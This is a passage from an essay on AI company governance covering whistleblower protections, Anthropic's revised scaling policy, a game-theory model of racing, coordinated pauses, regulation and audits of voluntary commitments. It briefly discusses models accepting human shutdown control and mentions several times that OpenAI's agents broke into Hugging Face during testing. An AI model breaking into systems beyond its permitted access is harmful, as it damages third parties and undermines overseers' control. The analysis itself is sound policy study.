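The draft's requirement is also nearly the opposite of what professional codes require. An engineer must sometimes defy an employer to protect the public, whereas Microsoft's models must accept human control. Requiring models to accept control is sensible while nobody can verify their values, because a model that overrides people for the public good may be wrong about what is good. But the four constraints would not prevent a reckless manager from starting a dangerous project. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the shutdown rule right for the machine, and point out that people must still settle who controls the switch and who decides to use it.

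The duty to object matters more as models do more of the work. Any of a hundred engineers building a system may notice a problem and refuse to continue, but if five engineers supervise a thousand agents that never question their instructions, only those five can object. A developer could partly compensate by authorising agents to report suspected breaches to a named person outside the project.

### What an objector risks

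In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign. He said the shares at risk made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

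Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never used that power and never would. It released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. The agreements probably kept some criticism from the public, but nobody can know how much, because people who sign them seldom explain their silence.

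The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, and many dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, support open criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protect people who go public after other routes fail. Companies can reasonably object that a public warning may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. The signatories accepted that secrets need protection and that employees should first use an adequate internal channel if one exists.

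California wrote part of this into Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform its directors each quarter. But the protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not be covered. It applies to reports to managers and public authorities, but not to posts on social media. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities.

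The European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report dangers as well as violations of law.

The law can compensate objectors who lose their jobs, but it cannot easily stop colleagues from avoiding them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose keeping objectors' names out of public decision records and disclosing the names only to the outside supervisor. They also propose forbidding punishment of anyone who objects, just as Toyota forbids punishing workers who stop its production line.

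### A complaint at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes rules for internal complaints. Suppose an engineer learns in early January that the company has been using a new model for large-scale autonomous research and has left it out of a risk report that should have covered it.

The engineer can report this anonymously or by name. Recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, record its findings and protect the engineer from retaliation.

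The board receives a quarterly update on all complaints, including unsubstantiated ones. It should hear sooner if the company substantiates a complaint and finds a material safety risk. Otherwise, if the next update comes at the end of March, the directors may not learn of a complaint made in early January until then. Anthropic "may" also inform the public, but has not promised to.

Including unsubstantiated complaints helps the directors notice if managers keep dismissing similar ones. Sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees also helps, since more people can spot an omission. But the process covers only breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks the policy itself permits something dangerous has no guaranteed route to the board. The policy also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, although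 the executives who receive complaints presumably work for him. Anthropic could fix much of this by letting staff send any serious safety concern directly to a director or a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The policy also bars Anthropic from including non-disparagement clauses in employment contracts that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist. OpenAI's old terms did not allow departing staff to do either.

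### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon believed neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

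Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving up those shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. A reporting channel for breaches of policy could do little with that complaint, because he objected to the company's whole strategy.

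Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. His estimate is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, and many researchers would put it much lower. His statement that Anthropic lacked a plan is stronger evidence, because he works on that problem and his employer had little to gain from his saying so.

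The Next Web infers that Hubinger accepts the argument that stopping would let someone less worried take the lead, but his quoted posts don't explain why he stayed. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, makes a fuller case for staying in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argues that only a competitive frontier company can use some ways of reducing the risk. Safety researchers there can study the newest models and change how the company trains them. If they all left, the company might carry on with people who cared less.

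Critics reply that a company that tries to stay at the frontier pushes its rivals to go faster, which may cancel out the benefit of its safety research. People who stay at a company can also get used to compromises. When Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Gizmodo reported.

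The two men's choices are easier to reconcile because their jobs differ. Coxon's work helped make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. Hubinger works on making models safer, and his departure could slow that work without slowing the rest of the company. The case for staying is therefore stronger for him than it was for Coxon, but it depends on whether managers act on what safety researchers find. Someone who stays for this reason may keep putting off leaving, so they could write down in advance what would make them go, such as a release over their team's objections, and show it to a colleague.

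One resignation seldom forces a company to change course, because the company can usually hire a replacement. A mass threat to leave can, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023, but employees have not used such a threat to stop a training run. More than a thousand people at AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, but a company loses nothing from a letter unless the signers are prepared to stop work.

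## Holding to a limit when rivals do not

If a developer halts a training run, someone else may do the work instead, just as they may if an engineer refuses to work on one. Companies often give this as their reason for not stopping. They describe AI development as a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back, though all would do better if all held back.

### The case against stopping alone

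A developer's clearest statement of the argument is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning has five premises:

- The danger to the public depends on what all developers do.
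- If one developer stops, the others carry on.
- The developer that stops falls behind and loses influence.
- The developers that overtake it are less careful.
- The lost influence would have prevented more harm than stopping does.

Anyone who accepts the first two can call a lone halt futile, but calling it harmful takes all five.

The danger depends on all developers, but one company's share of it can still matter. For misuse the share may be small, since a criminal whom one model refuses can use another that is equally capable. But a company can prevent accidents of its own whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of how OpenAI ran its tests, and OpenAI could have prevented that by stopping the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of a disastrous loss of control. The chance of at least one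 disaster in a year is then 5.9%. If one developer stops and the others don't speed up, the chance falls by about a third, to 4.0%.

Whether rivals follow a company's limit may depend on what it requires of them. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he encourages such imitation by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, and most such practices are much easier to copy than a halt. But he also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If so, the field should slow down somewhat when that company does.

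How far a company falls behind depends on how long it pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its six-week pause on 30 November. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause, but the rise suggests that they do not always punish restraint.

Developers cannot all be right if each believes that its rivals are less careful. SaferAI graded published frameworks and gave Anthropic and OpenAI almost equal scores, but xAI less than half as much, which suggests that the harm from losing a lead depends heavily on which rival takes it. A company that relies on the premise that its rivals are less careful should say which rival it means.

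The claim about influence is the hardest to test. Nobody has measured how much harm a safety-minded company prevents by staying at the frontier, and the company making the claim benefits from a high estimate. A company could also use this reasoning to justify any level of danger as long as some rival was worse. The argument is strong against one company halting all its work for a long time, but much weaker against a short halt or against stopping work that could cause an accident in the company's own systems.

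### A game with two companies

A simple game shows when to expect rivals to keep racing. Two companies decide at the same time whether to hold back or race. In each cell of the table, company A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company would still do better by breaking its promise.

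Real developers face each other again with every new model. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Let the discount factor d be the value a company puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). Racing brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d, or d ≥ 1/3, so it can be the better choice even for a fairly impatient company.

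The result changes if a company can race secretly for four rounds, because it gets 4 in each of them before the retaliation starts. Holding back is then worthwhile only if 3 ≥ 4(1 − d⁴) + d⁴, so d must be at least the fourth root of 1/3, or about 0.76.

The discount factor also falls if a company thinks the game may soon end. Suppose that a round lasts three months and that a company values next quarter's money at 97% of this quarter's. It also thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will win the race before the next quarter. Its discount factor is 0.97 × 0.7, or 0.68. That company would hold back if rivals could spot cheating immediately, but would cheat if it could hide its cheating for a year. Even patient companies may therefore stop holding back if they believe that AI will soon improve itself and give the leader an unbeatable advantage.

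### How long cheating can stay hidden

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways governments might check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat must eventually run something bigger and easier to notice. Companies could therefore police a limit on large training runs much more easily than a limit on research.

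Some of the checks on Scher's list already exist in other fields. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A less familiar idea is software that scans a company's code and reports only violations, so inspectors never see trade secrets. Someone would have to check that the company ran the software on all its code and that nobody had tampered with the software.

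Permanent retaliation also requires accurate detection, because a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. Companies could retaliate for a limited time instead, but this milder punishment deters only companies that care more about the future.

### Making it less profitable to race

Now suppose that racing alone pays 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so both companies can hold back even in a single round, without any threat of retaliation. However, it is also stable for both to race, because a company that holds back alone still gets 0, so each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A should therefore hold back if p is at least one half, whereas in the original game racing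 paid more at every value of p.

Fines, lost customers, the departure of valued staff or the danger itself could all reduce the payoff from racing. If racing alone brings a payoff of 4 when it goes well, but there is a one-in-five chance that the racer loses control of the model and gets −6 instead, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6, which is 2. Convincing evidence of danger might then provide some of the restraint that a treaty would. But a company that expects others to bear most of the damage will count only part of it.

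The game is much simpler than reality, where more than two developers of unequal strength choose how fast to go, not just whether to race. It still helps show where people disagree. People who call a lone pause pointless usually assume that the payoff from racing alone is about 4, while people who expect others to follow a good example assume that it is lower.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made what looked like a promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, and later withdrew it. Its first policy, from September 2023, set out packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy required Anthropic to pause development and release if a model was about to reach the next level of dangerous ability and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of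 causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund read this as an implied promise to pause.

The policy also had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then invest heavily in arguing for US government action. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle.

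Many readers took Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a binding commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *responsible scaling policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression.

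On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the wording that implied a pause. Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a pass did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
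- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a company that announced it had crossed a threshold could not expect them to act.
- **Impossible safeguards.** One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND has called its own top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund report another reason, that a company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it.

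Ambiguous tests are a real problem, and OpenAI's tests are ambiguous too. The argument from impossible safeguards is less convincing. The old policy required a pause when adequate safeguards were missing, so a safeguard that nobody could build was a reason to stop. It becomes a reason to continue only if stopping alone does harm, so the case for continuing depends mostly on the collective action argument. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, a lone pause while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

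### What Anthropic promises now

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop most state hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic also makes three conditional commitments, one of which applies only if it is well ahead of its rivals.

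| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
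| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation the collective action argument describes and probably the most dangerous one. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The standards of evidence are also hard to meet, because companies keep their progress secret. Anthropic has not promised to wait if it is unsure how close its rivals are.

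Williams and Freund notice that the rewrite reversed the policy's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the game, two companies with the old policy would hold back until one saw a reason to race, while two with the new policy could race without violating it and would do so until they had strong evidence about each other.

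If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, its risk report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve the report only if the marginal-risk argument played "a major role", so executives have some room to avoid that vote. Even so, the company has to tell the public that it is going ahead with something dangerous because others are, which the old escape clause did not clearly require.

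Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February and still listed the July version as current on 2 December. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research does not apply if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that such progress will probably continue at the same rate. That makes sense as a definition of runaway improvement, but the two conditional commitments that can require a delay depend on this threshold, so AI could be doing much of Anthropic's research before either commitment applied. The July version also reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see the unredacted risk report, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

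### GovAI's criticism and its partial defence

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but later became more positive. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, and keeping it would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. If the company instead admits the danger in a report and justifies the release, it will attract less attention. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

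They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a set level of capability. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have lobbied harder for it. They wrote in early 2026, before Amodei's proposals that autumn.

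They defend Anthropic by comparing three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions, the option they prefer. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they see the change as a smaller loss than others do. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, and its new risk reports cover some internal models and explain why the company went ahead.

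They are right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep, but they leave out the option of a smaller promise. Anthropic could, for example, have promised unconditionally to halt briefly after a containment failure, or to keep a model out of internal use until it passed a stated test. It paused some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and remained one of the leading developers, so it could have kept promises of that size without losing its position.

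### Pausing together

Developers could avoid the cost of stopping alone if they agreed to stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in 2023 with five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. The other developers are told, and they pause similar work too.
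4. The developer investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

During a pause, companies would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the experts did not have to define "sufficiently", and Alaga and Schuett do not specify that threshold or which models count as similar.

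Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organise the scheme. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange but the weakest. Under a contract, a company could still break the agreement and pay the penalty. They think the most promising option for the near term is a single auditor who tests every participant's models, tells the others about a failure and decides when work can resume. In the repeated game, such an auditor would shorten how long cheating stays hidden. Eventually they want a law that requires developers to test and pause. Any version needs protection against manipulation, since a company in the lead might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and one that is behind might do so to catch up.

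Competition law is a serious obstacle to agreements between rival developers to pause. Such agreements resemble price-fixing, in that each company gains by breaking the agreement but all gain by keeping it. Price-fixing harms customers, whereas a safety pause may benefit the public, but the law does not clearly separate the two. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may reject the defence that an agreement served the public. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

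Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk. Each company could make its own promise without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could relay test results so that rivals never talk directly. The companies should avoid terms about prices or output, should not punish firms that stay out, and should consult regulators first. Governments have also granted exemptions in other industries. Companies that follow the advice against punishment can still threaten to resume work if a rival cheats, which is the threat that keeps the repeated game stable, because resuming work is just a return to competition.

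A pause among Western companies might also help Chinese ones catch up. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this fear exaggerated, because pauses would be short, US export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies were wary of how the Communist Party would react to language models. The last reason has become less convincing, because by 2026 a Chinese model was good enough for Hugging Face to use in responding to the break-in.

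### Asking governments to set the pace

In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Senior leaders also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

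Employees could not bind their companies by signing the letter, but their signatures gave each company evidence that people at its rivals would accept a slower pace. That evidence matters if the payoff from racing alone is 2, because each company then needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. If the payoff is 4, the evidence makes no difference without enforcement.

In September Amodei called for evaluators inside companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. At that point he committed Anthropic to act alone only on the evaluators. His November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic is voluntarily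 trying a 14-day waiting period, which the speed limit would extend to perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model. The difference gives some idea of how much more a company may accept when its rivals must do the same.

Other developers were fairly receptive. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably in September. Politicians were less receptive. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) likewise found that the warnings had met political intransigence. By December, the November plan had received a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

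The White House instead offered a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Because all six companies signed, none can say that it alone accepted audits. But audits don't slow the companies down, so the accord does little about the race between them.

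### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that those rules serve the companies' own interests. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Critics on the left have also questioned the motives behind a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason may be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money. Karpf allows that Amodei may be sincere, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not be trusted to set the speed of that race.

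A sincere company trapped in the competition and a company that wanted a cartel would both ask for a rule that binds everyone, so the content of the rule is better evidence of motive than the request. Audits and paperwork cost a small company proportionally more, so they can protect the leaders unless the law exempts small developers, as Anthropic's policy recommends. The speed limit, a compulsory wait before using a stronger model, would hurt the leader most, since others could catch up in the meantime. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf says, the charge that it wants a cartel does not fit the speed limit well.

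Karpf's concern about who decides applies even if the proposals are good. Amodei would partly address this concern by giving the government the final say over risky training. Legislators could go further by setting the thresholds themselves, with advice from experts who own no shares in the companies. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027, so legislators who want an independent starting point have little time.

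### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all given safety frameworks legal force. New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to those in California's Senate Bill 53, and Illinois has a similar law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to write a safety framework and keep to it. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

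In the game, a penalty works if it reduces the payoff from racing alone to less than 3. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to do that for a company of Anthropic's size, but a fine set as a share of worldwide turnover might. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also favors those that promise little. If one developer weakens its framework, its rivals have a reason to weaken theirs.

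These laws may also not cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, such as a commitment to match careful competitors. To change the incentive to race, legislators would have to set a minimum level of protection themselves and apply it to every developer able to take the lead.

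## Whether companies have kept their promises

When regulators cannot enforce a promise, outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the company kept it. This is often unclear because companies word their promises loosely, revise them and do much of the relevant work in private.

### How to check a promise

A checker should first save the promise's exact text and date, because companies edit their web pages. The checker should then decide what would count as a breach before looking at any evidence. Otherwise, they can find a breach in almost anything, or in nothing. The evidence may show that the company kept, broke or withdrew the promise. Often it shows none of these, and the verdict should be "unknown". For example, a company may guard very well against dishonest employees but publish nothing about how it does so.

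In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report for every significant new model it released. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. The promise did not define a release or set a deadline for the report, so the report was late on a strict reading but on time by Google's, which treated the March version as experimental.

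Outsiders can't check even a precisely worded promise if they can't see the evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. But it had never published a schedule or the total amount of computing power it had secured, and it could in theory still deliver the rest through other teams by July 2027.

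A company that withdraws a promise before it is due has not broken it, but people who relied on the promise still lose something. It matters how much notice the company gave and whether keeping the promise was about to become burdensome.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies each made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the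 rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies had published nothing that earned a point. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34%. This low score is probably more damning than the one for security, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, while a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it.

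A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The companies had promised to publish reports but had not promised to disclose what they did to meet their other commitments, so Apple's score does not show that it broke most of its promises.

The scores can also be too generous. Four of the 30 questions were about ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and companies that made no such models automatically got all four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

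Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores describe the end of 2024 and do not cover the models or policies of 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. This promise is easy to check because it had a deadline and the frameworks had to be public. In December 2025, METR found 12 companies with a framework. All 12 were signatories, so eight of the 20 had still not published one. xAI had only a draft ready for the deadline and finished it six months later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind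 had all published frameworks before they signed, so they had little left to do for this part of the promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, four of which had no safety framework in June 2026. Two of the four, Mistral and Z.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish one and were by then 16 months late.

The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Whether this breaks the Seoul promise is debatable. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them and still comply with the text. But the text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, so a framework that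 lets a company go ahead because others are doing so is hard to reconcile with it.

### The 2026 safety index

For the institute's index, seven experts in AI research and governance graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including five companies' answers to a questionnaire. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

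| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Plans for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

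These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised nothing would get a poor grade without having broken a promise. The index does compare policies with conduct in some areas, such as the treatment of whistleblowers, where reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The contrast was sharpest at Meta, which had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company.

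The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. The institute campaigns as well as grading companies, and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a careful company could reasonably refuse to sign that statement.

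The grades are also out of date. The reviewers gave OpenAI the top mark for risk assessment, but their evidence ended seven weeks before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Military limits at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen resigned. Google said it would let the contract expire. It also published its best-known limit, a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

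Google's pledge left room for other military work, so Google did not obviously break it by winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. The $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 is harder to judge. Later reports indicated that it allowed object tracking and had provisions involving state-owned weapons makers, but the public cannot see how Israel has used the service.

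On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google cited a complex geopolitical landscape and argued that democracies should lead in AI. In spring 2026 about 600 employees asked Google not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. Soon afterwards the Pentagon reached a deal to use Gemini on classified networks. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google did not publicly seek firm guarantees on either.

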